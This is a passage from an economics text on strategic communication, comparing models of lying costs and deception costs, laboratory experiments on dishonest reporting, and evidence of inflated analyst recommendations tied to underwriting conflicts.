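Vagueness can also count as deception by this definition. Suppose the analyst could have told the client that the share was average, but she leaves him thinking that it is equally likely to be average or good. He then assigns a probability of one half to something false. Kartik and colleagues would say that she withheld information but did not deceive him.

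### When the literal truth is inaccurate

A student's grade depends on her ability, but also on which questions came up and how strictly the teacher marked. A graduate who accurately reports her grade tells the truth, but an employer who wants to know her ability gets a distorted measure of it. Bertomeu and Cheynel call this discrepancy *language noise*.

Suppose the rules define a truthful forecast as the output of a standard valuation formula. For a share worth t, the formula gives t + x, where x is the language noise. The analyst knows t and x, but the client sees only her claim, m. We measure values relative to what the client expected beforehand, so t can be negative. Both t and x are normally distributed around zero and independent of each other, and claims have no upper or lower limit.

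If the client's estimate of the share's value after reading her claim is P, the analyst's payoff is

P − (c/2)(m − t − x)² − (e/2)(P − t)².

She always wants a higher estimate. The second term, the lying cost, depends on how far her claim is from the formula's figure. The third, the *deception cost*, depends on how far the client's estimate is from what she knows. A fine for misreporting the formula's figure would raise c. Paying damages to misled clients, sharing their losses or feeling guilty about misleading them would raise e.

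The analyst in earlier sections already had a deception cost. Her loss from a purchase of a was (a − t − b)², which expands to (a − t)² − 2b(a − t) + b², so she wanted the client to buy more but also disliked his errors. If we rescale her payoff so that the benefit of a higher purchase is 1 per unit, the deception cost is e = 1/b and the lying cost is c = k/b, so a small bias is equivalent to a high deception cost.

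### Solving for the client's response

Bertomeu and Cheynel look for an equilibrium in which the client's estimate rises by a constant amount, β, for each unit that the analyst adds to her claim. She raises her claim until

β = c(m − t − x) + eβ(P − t).

The left-hand side is what she gains from a slightly higher claim, and the right-hand side is what it adds to her lying and deception costs. The client's estimates are right on average, so the last term averages zero and her average exaggeration is β/c.

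The same condition tells us what her claims reveal. Solving it for m shows that her claim varies with t + wx, where

w = c/(c + eβ).

If w = 1, she passes on all the noise in the formula, and if w = 0, she removes it. When t and x both have variance 1, the client learns a share 1/(1 + w²) of the variance of t.

The client's sensitivity β must also be the best response to claims of this kind. Combining the two requirements gives

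−eβ² + β(eλ − cΔ) + c = 0.

Here Δ is the variance of the formula's figure divided by the variance of the state. The constant λ is 1 if the analyst observes the state perfectly and lower if her estimate of it is noisy. The equation has one positive solution whenever c is above zero.

The table uses a perfectly informed analyst and a variance of 1 for both the state and the noise, so λ = 1 and Δ = 2. Her average loss is the sum of the two expected costs.

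| c | e | Sensitivity β | Average exaggeration | Share of variance the client learns | Analyst's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 52% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 72% | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 9.1 | 99% | 4.18 |

If a share is worth 1 but the formula values it at 0, the client's estimate is 0 when there is only a lying cost. The estimate is 0.28 when c = 1 and e = 1, and 0.89 when c = 0.1 and e = 1.

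### Why a stiffer lying penalty conveys less

If the analyst has no deception cost, she has no reason to correct the formula. She reports its figure plus a fixed markup, which the client subtracts. Doubling c halves the markup, but the client still learns 50%.

A deception cost gives her a reason to correct for the formula's errors. She adds more to her claim when the formula undervalues the share and less when it overvalues it. But every correction counts as a lie under the formula, so a higher lying penalty discourages corrections as well as exaggeration. When the lying penalty c rises from 0.1 to 1 at e = 1, average exaggeration falls from 9.1 to 0.62, and the fraction that the client learns falls from 99% to 72%.

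This reverses the result for a bounded scale without language noise, where a higher lying cost never left the client knowing less.

Raising the deception cost has the opposite effects. At c = 1, raising e from 0 to 1 increases what the client learns from 50% to 72% and her average exaggeration from 0.50 to 0.62. Her claims contain less noise, so he responds to them more strongly, and she gains more from each unit of exaggeration. The deception cost doesn't restrain the average exaggeration, because the client expects it and isn't misled by it.

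As c falls towards zero with e fixed, w also falls towards zero and the client learns everything. Bertomeu and Cheynel say in their introduction that this holds for any deception cost, but it fails at e = 0, where the client learns 50% however small c is.

### High deception costs and some tolerance for lying

Dividing the equation for β by c shows that how much the client learns depends only on the ratio e/c. Every pair in this table has a ratio of 10, so he learns 99% in each case, but the analyst's losses differ.

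| c | e | Average exaggeration | Analyst's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.1 | 4.18 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.09 | 4.55 |

At c = 0.1, her loss comes almost entirely from exaggeration. At c = 10 she exaggerates very little, but she has to depart from the formula whenever it is wrong, and each departure carries a heavy penalty.

Bertomeu and Cheynel therefore recommend a very high deception cost, e, and a moderate lying cost, c. As e grows without limit, the value of c that minimises the analyst's loss approaches λ divided by the standard deviation of the language noise. The regulator should therefore be more lenient about literal falsehood when language is noisier. In the example, the best value of c is 1, and the analyst's loss approaches 1.

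Even this moderate lying cost isn't always better than none. Without a lying cost, the analyst could report intervals, as in cheap talk. A very high deception cost would make those intervals very fine, and her loss would approach 0.89 in the example. Bertomeu and Cheynel show that when nearly everything is revealed, she prefers some lying cost only if the language is precise enough. If she is perfectly informed, this means the state's standard deviation must be more than about 1.13 times that of the noise.

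They also consider a penalty that treats the two offences together. It adds a term that raises the penalty when the claim and the client's estimate are both too high, and lowers it when one is too high and the other too low. With c = 1 and e = 100, the largest such term that never makes the total penalty negative turns it into

½[(m − t − x) + 10(P − t)]².

An analyst whose claim exceeds the formula's figure by 1 now incurs no penalty if the client still undervalues the share by 0.1. The client learns 99%, as in the table above, but the analyst's average loss is only about 0.004 because corrections that offset an error in his estimate no longer carry a heavy penalty.

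To impose such a penalty, the regulator has to know the share's true value and what the client believed. In an extension, Bertomeu and Cheynel suppose that the enforcer has to judge deception from only the claim and the formula's figure. The deception penalty then achieves nothing, and in the example the client again learns 50%. A court can penalise deception effectively only if the truth eventually comes out. Otherwise, a deception cost has to come from the analyst's own interests, for instance because she invests alongside the client. Since e = 1/b, this amounts to reducing her bias.

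### When only the sender can see the standard

An analyst may also be held to a standard that her client can't see, such as the valuation model in *Private Languages*. Bertomeu calls such a standard an *anchor*.

One of his examples uses normally distributed states and noise, with the quadratic losses of earlier sections. If both variances are 1, its solution gives the same numbers as above. The client learns 99% at k = 0.1, 72% at k = 1 and 52% at k = 10, whatever the analyst's bias. Under stricter compliance (higher k), she reports her model's figure more faithfully, including its errors, so the client learns less about the share itself.

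Like the client, the analyst in this example prefers k = 0.1 to k = 1 if her bias is below about 0.19, because she too loses when he makes mistakes. If her bias is larger, she would exaggerate so much at k = 0.1 that she prefers the stricter rule, k = 1.

An anchor can help the client even if it is unrelated to the share. Suppose the analyst draws a random number and bears a cost for departing from it. If she knows the share is good, she gains more from raising the client's purchase, so she adds more to the number. The client can't see the number, but a high report is still a sign of a good share. In the example with normal distributions, this equilibrium exists only if the lying cost exactly matches the noise. If the state and the random number both have a variance of 1, k must be 1. If the analyst has any bias, she would rather the client ignored her.

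Analysts often attach a label such as "buy" or "hold" to a price target. Bertomeu treats the label as cheap talk and the target as an anchored report, and assumes the analyst chooses the label before she sees the model's figure. The same target then leads to a larger purchase when the label is "buy" than when it is "hold".

When the bias is small, both sides do best with labels alone, next best with labels and targets, and worst with targets alone. Cheap talk already allows narrow intervals at a small bias, so a target adds little within each one. It also makes the higher label more attractive to an analyst at the boundary, so the intervals have to widen to keep her from exaggerating. But in one of his examples, with a bias of 0.5, the intervals are so wide that adding targets helps both sides.

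### Hidden motives and hidden skill

The argument against stiff lying penalties assumes that the client knows how much the analyst gains from a higher estimate. Bertomeu and Cheynel relax this assumption in another extension, where the analyst's payoff from the client's estimate is yP and only she knows y. A high claim might now mean that the share is good or that the analyst has an unusually strong motive to exaggerate.

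The table shows the share of the variance that the client learns when e = 1. The state has a variance of 1, and so does each source of confusion that is present.

| c | Language noise only | Hidden motive only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 64% | 62% |
| 1 | 72% | 84% | 65% |
| 10 | 52% | 99% | 52% |

A higher lying cost c weakens the effect of hidden motives because analysts with strong motives exaggerate less. With hidden motives alone, the client therefore learns more as c rises. If language is also noisy, he learns most, about 67%, at an intermediate lying cost of c = 0.5.

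Hidden motives also prevent full revelation when lying costs are very small. As c falls towards zero, the analyst's claim reveals the estimate she most wants the client to hold, t + y/e. He can't separate t from y/e, and in the example he learns 50%. A step in Bertomeu and Cheynel's proof implies that he would learn nothing, but their formula for his remaining uncertainty gives one half.

Frankel and Kartik (2019) model senders who differ in their ability to manipulate. Bertomeu describes the model's subject as information that becomes muddled because only the sender knows how well she can game the signal. Hidden skill has much the same effect as a hidden motive. With only a lying cost, an analyst who can falsify a report at half the usual cost exaggerates twice as much, so a client who doesn't know her skill can't tell how much to subtract.

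Skill can also take the form of language noise. Bertomeu and Cheynel mention a salesperson whose persuasiveness produces a more favourable signal for the same underlying quality. A high penalty for lying doesn't remove that advantage, because the favourable signal is literally true. Before raising penalties, a regulator therefore needs to know whether skilled senders look better even when they comply with the standard or only find it easier to depart from it.

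### Deception measured against what the receiver expects

In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, the analyst's expected deception cost is e/2 times the variance that remains after the client reads her claim. She therefore incurs this cost whenever she leaves him uncertain, even if she does exactly what he expects. In Eilat and Neeman's model, by contrast, an analyst deceives only if she departs from the reporting rule that the client expects, and the cost depends on how far this moves his belief from the one he should have formed. Nobody deceives in equilibrium, but the cost determines which rules analysts are willing to follow.

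They apply this idea to the cheap talk benchmark, with qualities from 0 to 1. If the analyst's message leads to a purchase that is δ away from the one her expected message would have produced, she bears a cost of αδ. Suppose every type reveals itself. By passing for a type δ higher, she changes her loss by

δ² − 2bδ + αδ.

This is never negative if α is at least 2b, so full revelation is an equilibrium. A squared deception cost alone would not achieve this, because it is close to zero for small distortions. With a proportional cost, even the smallest distortion costs α per unit, which must at least equal the gain of 2b per unit.

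When α is below 2b, the analyst's best equilibrium divides the scale as in the benchmark, but with a bias of b − α/2 instead of b. At b = 0.1, cheap talk allows two intervals. A deception cost of α = 0.1 halves the effective bias and allows three, α = 0.18 allows seven, and α = 0.2 allows full revelation. Unlike the cutoff equilibrium under a lying cost, no equilibrium in this model has some types separating and others pooling. The cost of passing for a slightly higher type is the same everywhere on the scale, so if any range of types can separate, all types can.

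As α varies, the model ranges from cheap talk to *full commitment*, where the sender can bind herself in advance to any reporting rule. Eilat and Neeman illustrate this with a two-state example. A share is good with probability one third, and the client buys it if he thinks it is at least as likely to be good as bad. The analyst gains 1 if the client buys, whatever the share's quality.

- Without a deception cost, she would always recommend the share, so the client ignores her and never buys. Her payoff is 0.
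- If the cost equals the change in the client's estimate of the probability that the share is good, she can reveal the truth. Recommending a bad share would gain her 1, but it would also raise his estimate from 0 to 1 and cost her 1. Her expected payoff is one third.
- If deception is infinitely costly, she can announce that she will recommend every good share and half the bad ones, and the client will trust her to keep to this. A recommended share is then equally likely to be good or bad, so he buys it. Her expected payoff is two thirds.

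The infinite cost helps the analyst but not the client. He makes the wrong decision one third of the time, just as he would if he ignored her. When she reveals the truth, he makes no mistakes. By Eilat and Neeman's standard she doesn't deceive him, because he knows that half her recommendations are bad. A penalty for deception can therefore make her keep to a reporting rule without ensuring that the rule is informative.

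### How far the results depend on their assumptions

The results for very small lying costs hold only if the scale has no upper limit. With c = 0.1 and e = 1, the average claim is 9.1, although the state has a standard deviation of only 1. If the highest possible claim were 5, hardly any analyst could make the equilibrium claim. Reports would pool at the top of the scale and reveal little, as they did without language noise. But at a very high c, analysts would still report the formula's figure, errors included. On a bounded scale with a noisy language, the client therefore probably learns most at an intermediate penalty, even if he knows the analyst's motives.

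In the cutoff equilibrium on a bounded scale, nobody gave a rating between 0.90 and 1. Bertomeu proves that such a gap can't occur in the middle of the scale if the client responds smoothly and analysts' private anchors vary enough. Analysts with shares of the same quality then give a continuous range of ratings, though they can still pool at the top.

The assumption of normal distributions affects the analyst's loss more than what the client learns. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, her loss grows without limit as c falls towards zero because there is no lowest state, and each type must exaggerate enough to stand apart from all the types below it. Bertomeu's finding that clients learn almost everything when lying costs are very small doesn't depend on normal distributions. It covers states in a bounded range, where the analyst's average lying cost approaches a finite limit. For qualities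 spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a bias of 0.1, that limit is 0.1, the same as without noise. However, the proof assumes that clients' reactions approach those in the noiseless equilibrium as the cost vanishes, and that the range of reports is unlimited.

There are reasons beyond convenience to focus on linear strategies. Bertomeu and Cheynel show that if the client and the analyst repeatedly adjust to each other, they converge to the linear equilibrium. With c = 1 and e = 1, a client who starts by believing every claim has a sensitivity of 1. He lowers it to 0.80, then to 0.70 and 0.65, and eventually to 0.62. A client who starts by ignoring every claim ends up at the same value. They also prove that this is the only equilibrium in which the client's estimate rises continuously with the claim and the analyst always has a single best report.

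That class leaves out a second linear equilibrium, in which the client takes higher claims as worse news. It exists whenever both costs are above zero. With c = 0.1 and e = 1, the client learns only 1% in this equilibrium, but the analyst's average loss is 0.62 instead of 4.18. Her loss would fall further, to 0.50, if he ignored her and she reported the formula's figure. Bertomeu and Cheynel accept that an analyst facing such a small lying cost would probably refuse to report if she could.

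## Laboratory measurements of lying costs and credulity

The models take the lying cost k and the naive share q as given. Economists have tried to measure them by paying volunteers to report numbers. In some experiments the report determines only the volunteer's own pay and no receiver interprets it, so any restraint comes from how she feels about lying. In others she advises a receiver who chooses an action, and her restraint may also depend on what she expects him to believe.

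### Lies that hurt another person

In Uri Gneezy's 2005 experiments, a sender knew which of two states was true and reported it, truthfully or not, to a receiver, who then chose an action. A successful lie earned the sender money at the receiver's expense. Gneezy varied the sender's gain and the receiver's loss, and concluded that people consider both. The average person preferred not to lie when lying would earn her a little and cost the receiver a lot.

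Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you*, showed that the same data fit a simpler hypothesis, that some people never lie and everyone else lies whenever they prefer the outcome that lying brings. Suppose half of 100 senders never lie. If 80 would prefer the outcome of a certain lie, about 40 tell it. If another lie would hurt the receiver so much that only 40 prefer its outcome, about 20 tell it. Lying falls by half only because fewer people want the outcome. In similar experiments of their own, Hurkens and Kartik confirmed that some people are averse to lying and could not reject the hypothesis.

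If the hypothesis is right, people either refuse even tiny lies or lie freely, so the squared cost describes nobody. Chen's model, in which some senders always tell the truth, would describe them better. But failing to reject a hypothesis is weak support for it, and a game with only one possible lie can't show how the cost changes with the size of the lie. A true message isn't clear evidence of honesty either, because a sender who expects the receiver to distrust her can mislead him by telling the truth.

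### Reporting a die roll

The die-roll design, which Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) described in a working paper and Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi published in 2013, has no receiver. A subject rolls a die in private and reports the result, and the experimenter pays her according to the report. He can't detect individual lies, but he knows how often each number should come up, so he can tell how far a group's reports depart from honesty.

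Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this design or close variants, with more than 44,000 subjects in 47 countries. They rescaled the reports so that the worst-paying report counts as −1, the best-paying as +1, and the average of an honest group as 0. The average report was 0.234, whereas it would have been 1 if everyone cared only about money. If the best report paid $1 and the worst paid nothing, this average would correspond to earnings of about 62 cents, compared with 50 cents for honest subjects. Subjects gave up roughly three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

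Higher stakes made little difference. The maximum gain from misreporting ranged from a few cents to $50, and an extra dollar changed the average by no more than 0.005. Subjects who reported repeatedly did not learn to lie more either.

The reports also give evidence about the shape of the lying cost. With a fixed cost, a subject who lies at all has no reason to stop short of the best-paying report. With a squared cost, she might report a 3 as a 5, because reporting a 6 would add more to her lying cost than to her pay. In almost all treatments with six equally likely outcomes, subjects gave the second-best-paying report more than one time in six, which a fixed cost alone can't explain.

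A squared cost isn't the only alternative. A subject who wants to appear honest may avoid the best-paying report because it looks suspicious.

### Being honest and appearing honest

To separate these explanations, Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with 1,610 students. In one of them, students privately drew a chip from an envelope and reported whether it was worth £4 or £10. The share of chips worth £10 was one in ten for a group of 146 students and six in ten for a group of 328. About 131 students in each group would be expected to draw £4, but 80 reported it in the first group and 43 in the second. If nobody who drew £10 reported £4, about 39% of the students with a £4 chip lied in the first group and 67% in the second.

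A lying cost that depends only on the claim and the truth can't explain this difference, whatever its shape, because the only profitable lie was the same in both groups. But a report of £10 looked much more suspicious in the first group. By the same arithmetic, about 78% of the students who reported £10 in that group were lying, compared with 31% in the second.

Another experiment varied whether the experimenters could find out the truth. In one group, 155 students privately drew a chip numbered from 1 to 10 and were paid, in pounds, whatever number they wrote down. In the other group, 133 students drew a number on a computer, which recorded it, and were meant to take that many £1 coins from an envelope. The experimenters could compare the missing coins with the recorded number, but they couldn't tell which student had sat at which desk, so nobody could be punished. Students still claimed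 much less when the computer recorded the draw. Observability may not be the only reason, because taking coins may also feel different from writing a number.

Students did not lie more when they thought that others lied. Abeler and colleagues asked 340 students to imagine results of the £4 and £10 experiment in which either few or many people reported £10. Students who imagined few guessed on average that 41% had actually reported £10, while those who imagined many guessed 62%. When the students then drew a chip themselves, 55% of the first group and 49% of the second reported £10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to detect differences below about 15 percentage points, but it provides no evidence that exaggeration spreads by imitation.

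Of the many models that Abeler and colleagues considered, only two were consistent with all the results. Both combine a direct cost of lying with a concern for reputation. A simple version gives a subject who reports r a payoff of

r − c − θΛ(r),

where she bears the fixed cost c only if she lies, Λ(r) is the share of liars among people who report r, and θ measures how much she cares about looking like one of them. With c = 3 and θ spread evenly between 0 and 12, the model predicts that 27% of subjects report a 6, 20% a 5 and only 7% a 1, which is close to the actual averages. Abeler and colleagues chose these numbers to match the die-roll data, but the model also reproduces the rise in lying when high chips are more common.

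The concern for reputation can't replace the lying cost in the cutoff equilibrium, where a strategic client knows that practically every rating above 0 is a lie. If the analyst cares only about how likely it seems that she lied, a rating of 0.9 is no worse for her than 0.5, so this concern doesn't stop her from claiming slightly more. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2018) assume instead that people care how much others think they have over-reported. That would discourage high claims, but everyone who made a given claim would bear the same cost, whatever the truth, so high claims would be no harder for worse types than for better ones.

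Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) also varied the distribution of true states and whether the experimenter could observe them. Abeler and colleagues report that the results were similar to their own. In Gneezy and colleagues' model, the direct cost of a lie depends on how much money it brings. When pay is proportional to the report, larger lies are also more profitable, so the standard design can't distinguish a dislike of larger lies from a dislike of more profitable ones. This matters for the analyst because, in Kartik's model, her lying cost depends only on the distance between her claim and the truth.

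No single value of k is likely to apply everywhere. *The truth about lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined 565 experiments that used die rolls, coin flips, puzzles and sender–receiver games, and measured dishonesty varied with the design. Hertwig concludes in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying* that dishonesty is "not simply an individual characteristic" but also depends on the situation.

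### More information than cheap talk allows

In the sender–receiver experiments, the sender's pay doesn't depend on her message, so economists can compare the results directly with the cheap talk benchmark. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, found that senders conveyed less information when interests diverged more, as the benchmark predicts. But they also found what economists call *overcommunication*, meaning that messages were more informative than the most informative equilibrium allows and receivers relied on them more than that equilibrium predicts.

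Average payoffs were nevertheless very close to those in the most informative equilibrium. With a lying cost and fully strategic receivers, the extra information should have raised the receivers' payoffs above that level. Mistakes probably offset much of this gain. Cai and Wang attributed their results to limits on reasoning rather than to lying costs.

De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Money talks*, tested Kartik's equilibrium against several others. States were evenly spread from 0 to 10, and payoffs had the same squared form as in the benchmark, with a bias of 1, 2 or 4. Sixty subjects played at each bias level, keeping the role of sender or receiver for 45 rounds and changing partners after every round. Besides sending a message from 0 to 10, the sender could "burn" some of her own money, and the receiver saw how much. After each round, subjects learned what had happened and could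 look up recent results from their group.

Senders inflated their messages, and more so when the bias was larger. Different low types still sent different messages, while high types tended to claim 10. In a statistical comparison of the models, Kartik's equilibrium fitted the senders' choices best, even though the experiment imposed no monetary penalty for lying.

The table shows how closely the receivers' actions followed the state in the last 20 rounds, and the values of k that best fit the senders' and the receivers' behavior. The cutoffs in brackets come from putting those values of k into the cutoff equation.

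| Bias | Correlation of state and action | Correlation under the most informative cheap talk | k for senders (cutoff) | k for receivers (cutoff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.23 (6.1) | 0.36 (7.0) |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.15 (2.7) | 0.28 (3.9) |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 (0) | 0.15 (0) |

Dividing all states, claims and actions by 10 leaves k unchanged, so these biases correspond to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1.

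With a k of 0.23, the lying cost is small in monetary terms. At a bias of 1, the type just below the cutoff exaggerates by 3.9, which carries a lying cost of 0.23 × 3.9², or about 3.5 points, worth about four eurocents in this experiment.

If k measured a stable dislike of lying, it should not depend on the bias. De Haan and colleagues reject a constant k for both senders and receivers. They suggest that people find it harder to lie to those whose interests are closer to their own. But part of the fall in the senders' estimates results from the model itself. At a bias of 1, without free comments, the cutoff equilibrium exists only if k is at least about 0.22, so the estimate could not have been 0.15. The receivers' estimates also fall, which this limit doesn't explain.

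The estimate is even less informative about lying costs at a bias of 4. The model predicts that everyone claims 10 whenever k is 0.15 or below, so all these values fit the senders' messages equally well. The receiver then learns nothing, just as in cheap talk, so the two models should fit the receivers' actions about equally well, and they do. By De Haan and colleagues' own likelihood figures, cheap talk fits slightly better at this bias, while the lying-cost model has slightly smaller squared errors. They nevertheless write that the lying-cost model does better at every bias.

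### Lying costs or limited reasoning?

Overcommunication doesn't show that senders dislike lying, because a sender with no lying cost may also overcommunicate if she thinks only a step or two ahead about exaggeration and discounting. She may add b to the truth, or 2b if she expects the receiver to subtract b, and he can then learn a great deal from her message.

A sender may also believe, rightly or wrongly, that some receivers are naive. By the formula k = q/(1 − q), where q is the naive share, a k of 0.23 corresponds to a q of about 19%.

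The table compares what a sender would claim under each explanation when the bias is 1. The first two columns of claims use the least-cost equilibrium.

| True state | Lying cost, k = 0.23 | Naive share of 19% | Two steps of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 5 |
| 6 | 9.9 | 10 | 8 |

All three explanations predict inflated but informative messages. Their predictions differ most clearly for the lowest type, who tells the truth only if lying is costly. Under two-step reasoning, she exaggerates as much as the other types. But senders in an experiment reason to different depths and dislike lying to different degrees, so averages can hide these differences in predictions.

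Receivers' mistakes also help distinguish lying costs from limited strategic reasoning. In the lying-cost equilibrium, receivers subtract the right amount on average. If people think only a few steps ahead, a receiver who expects senders to add b subtracts too little from the messages of those who add 2b. De Haan and colleagues estimated how much senders exaggerated and how much receivers subtracted for messages above 9 from senders who burned no money. At a bias of 1, senders exaggerated by 1.56 and receivers subtracted 1.54. The figures were 2.64 and 2.58 at a bias of 2, and 4.82 and 4.22 at a bias of 4. Receivers thus subtracted almost the right amount at the two smaller biases but too little at the largest.

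This looks like equilibrium behavior, but it doesn't require much strategic thought. A receiver who had seen recent messages next to the true states could learn to subtract 1.5 without asking why senders exaggerate. Senders exaggerated somewhat more in the last 20 rounds than in the first 25. A stable dislike of lying would not weaken with practice, so some of the early honesty probably came from inexperience.

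Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010) recorded eye movements and pupil dilation while senders chose their messages, and used these measurements to infer the true state. Their senders also overcommunicated. Eye movements can help separate the explanations because they show which payoffs a sender examines. A sender who never looks at the receiver's payoffs is unlikely to be working out how he will discount her message.

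Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, combined strategic communication with non-strategic communication, in which a subject can't gain by anticipating an opponent's reaction, and had subjects decide in teams. In the strategic part, the vast majority of truthful choices were also best responses to subjects' beliefs about their opponents, so a dislike of lying was not needed to explain them.

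This weakens the case for reading k as a measure of conscience, but conscience may still play a part. A person who dislikes lying may also expect others to be honest and trusting, so a truthful message may suit both her conscience and her beliefs. The die-roll experiments show that many people give up money to be honest even when there is no opponent to outguess. They don't show how much of that honesty remains when someone plays against a receiver who expects her to exaggerate.

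### Does the cutoff appear in the data?

The experiment by de Haan and colleagues produced the pattern that Kartik's model predicts. At biases of 1 and 2, low types mostly revealed themselves through inflated messages, high types bunched at 10, and the bunching spread further down the scale when the bias was larger. The cheap talk benchmark predicts neither the separation nor the inflation.

Limited reasoning produces a similar pattern, however. If every sender adds 2b until she reaches the top of the scale, all types above 10 − 2b claim 10. The cutoffs would be 8, 6 and 2 at the three biases, instead of the 6.1, 2.7 and 0 that the senders' estimates of k imply. Bunching at the top therefore shows that senders inflate their messages, but it doesn't show why.

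The money that senders burned is more informative. At a bias of 1, about 31% of senders with a state above 7.5 burned money, compared with 2% of those with a state below 2.5. At a bias of 4, the shares were 42% and 14%. Receivers chose higher actions when a high message came with burned money, and they were right to, because senders who burned money exaggerated less. A sender who expected the receiver to take a claim of 10 literally would have had little reason to burn money for extra credibility. Many senders with high states therefore seem to have understood that those with lower states were also claiming 10.

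Subjects still burned much less money than full separation would require. In the first 20 rounds of an additional treatment, 40 subjects could communicate only by burning money, and they learned to do it. When the experimenters then allowed messages, these subjects soon burned much less, so confusion about how to use money burning does not explain the small amounts in the main treatments.

At a bias of 4, the cutoff model underestimates communication. With the fitted k, it predicts that every sender will claim 10 and the receiver will learn nothing, but messages had a correlation of 0.33 with the state, and actions a correlation of 0.30. This information helped receivers only a little. Their actions missed the state by 2.45 on average, compared with 2.51 if they had ignored the sender. A few honest or inexperienced senders among many who claim 10 could produce this result, but a model with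 one k for everyone leaves out such differences between senders.

Experimenters could test the lying-cost model more directly by setting k themselves. In the experiment by de Haan and colleagues, k is chosen to fit the data. If senders instead had to pay a fine of k(m − t)², experimenters could use the cutoff equation to predict, before anyone played, where pooling would start. They could also let senders claim up to 20 when no state is above 10, so that the top of the scale no longer limits how much the higher types can exaggerate. Under a lying cost, the exaggeration should start at zero in the lowest state and level off towards b/k, whereas two-step reasoners should add 2b in every state.

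## Inflated reports in finance, accounting and grading

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't see what the sender knew when she wrote her report. They have to infer exaggeration from what happened later, such as a share's returns, or from gaps and spikes in the distribution of reports.

### Analysts whose banks want business

When a company first sells shares to the public, the bank managing the sale (the lead underwriter) usually has one of its own analysts cover the shares afterwards. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) studied 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Analysts who helped win underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times those of other analysts, so their bias was visible in their pay.

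The table compares 112 "buy" recommendations from lead underwriters' analysts with 102 from other brokers. Returns are relative to companies of similar size.

| Average return | Lead underwriter's analyst | Other brokers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Twelve months from it | −5.3% | +13.1% |

After a year, the recommendations of the underwriters' analysts had done 18 percentage points worse than those of their rivals, even though the underwriters' analysts had examined these companies closely and might have known more. Differences in skill between brokers don't explain this, because 12 of 14 large brokers did better when they recommended companies that weren't their clients. Prices rose less after an underwriter's recommendation, which suggests that investors discounted it somewhat, although chance could explain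 that difference. Any discount was too small, because the later returns still differed.

These returns show that the underwriters' analysts were too optimistic, but not that they were lying. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, point out that a bank that agrees to finance a company probably thinks well of it, perhaps too well. An analyst who shares that view reports honestly, so a lying cost would not restrain her. But some of the optimism was probably insincere. Michaely and Womack quote an internal Morgan Stanley memo that proposed a policy of making no negative comments about the bank's clients.

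### Who discounts the ratings

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) examined 121,130 recommendations made from late 1993 to 2002 on shares traded in New York. Fewer than 5% were "sell" or "strong sell". On a scale from 1 to 5, analysts without underwriting ties gave an average rating of 3.76, and those with ties gave ratings about 0.25 higher.

To see how investors reacted, they separated trades below $20,000, mostly made by individuals, from trades above $50,000, mostly made by institutions. The table shows reactions to analysts without underwriting ties, up to mid-2001.

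| Recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Buy | Buy, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No clear reaction | Buy |
| Hold | Sell | No clear reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sell | Sell |

Large traders in effect lower each rating by one level, as a strategic receiver would, while small traders take ratings literally. Large traders, but not small ones, discount positive ratings further when the analyst's bank has underwriting ties. Small traders earned 4 to 5 percentage points less a year for each dollar traded.

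Individual investors may find it hard to learn which banks have ties to which companies. That could explain why they treat all analysts alike, but not why they take "hold" literally when analysts hardly ever say "sell". They also don't favour ratings from brokers that never underwrite securities, even though these brokers are easy to identify and their ratings are the least inflated.

This is good evidence that some investors are naive, but it doesn't show what keeps the analyst from exaggerating more. Suppose large traders are right to subtract one level. On a scale without limits, a lying cost alone gives a markup of b/k, and a naive share q alone gives b/q. A bias of a fifth of a level would produce that discount if k were 0.2 and nobody were naive, or if there were no lying cost and naive investors made up 20% of the market.

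The top of the scale matters less than the cutoff equilibrium would suggest. If analysts simply raised each rating by one level, up to the top of the scale, "strong buy" should be very common, but analysts with underwriting ties gave "buy" most often. "Sell" ratings may also be rare partly because analysts can largely choose which smaller companies to cover, and they tend to choose those they like.

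Analysts without underwriting ties are not an unbiased benchmark, because their banks may want a company's business in future. *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) therefore considers pressure from potential as well as current clients, including clients for services such as merger advice. In Malmendier and Shanthikumar's data, analysts whose banks would underwrite a company's shares within the next two years rated it "buy" or "strong buy" more than 85% of the time.

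In 2002 and 2003, new American rules and a settlement with leading investment banks were meant to separate research from the banks' other business. Ratings were already changing. Analysts whose banks had recently underwritten a company's shares gave 154 "sell" or "strong sell" ratings in the whole sample, 69 of them in 2002. Morgan Stanley, whose analysts the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating, issued 22 of those 69.

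More "sell" ratings would not by themselves prove that such reforms work. If banks start to write "sell" where they used to write "hold", and every investor knows it, investors learn no more from the ratings than before. Better evidence would be that underwriters' recommendations no longer perform worse than other banks' recommendations, or that large traders stop selling when they read "hold".

### Profits that investors expect managers to inflate

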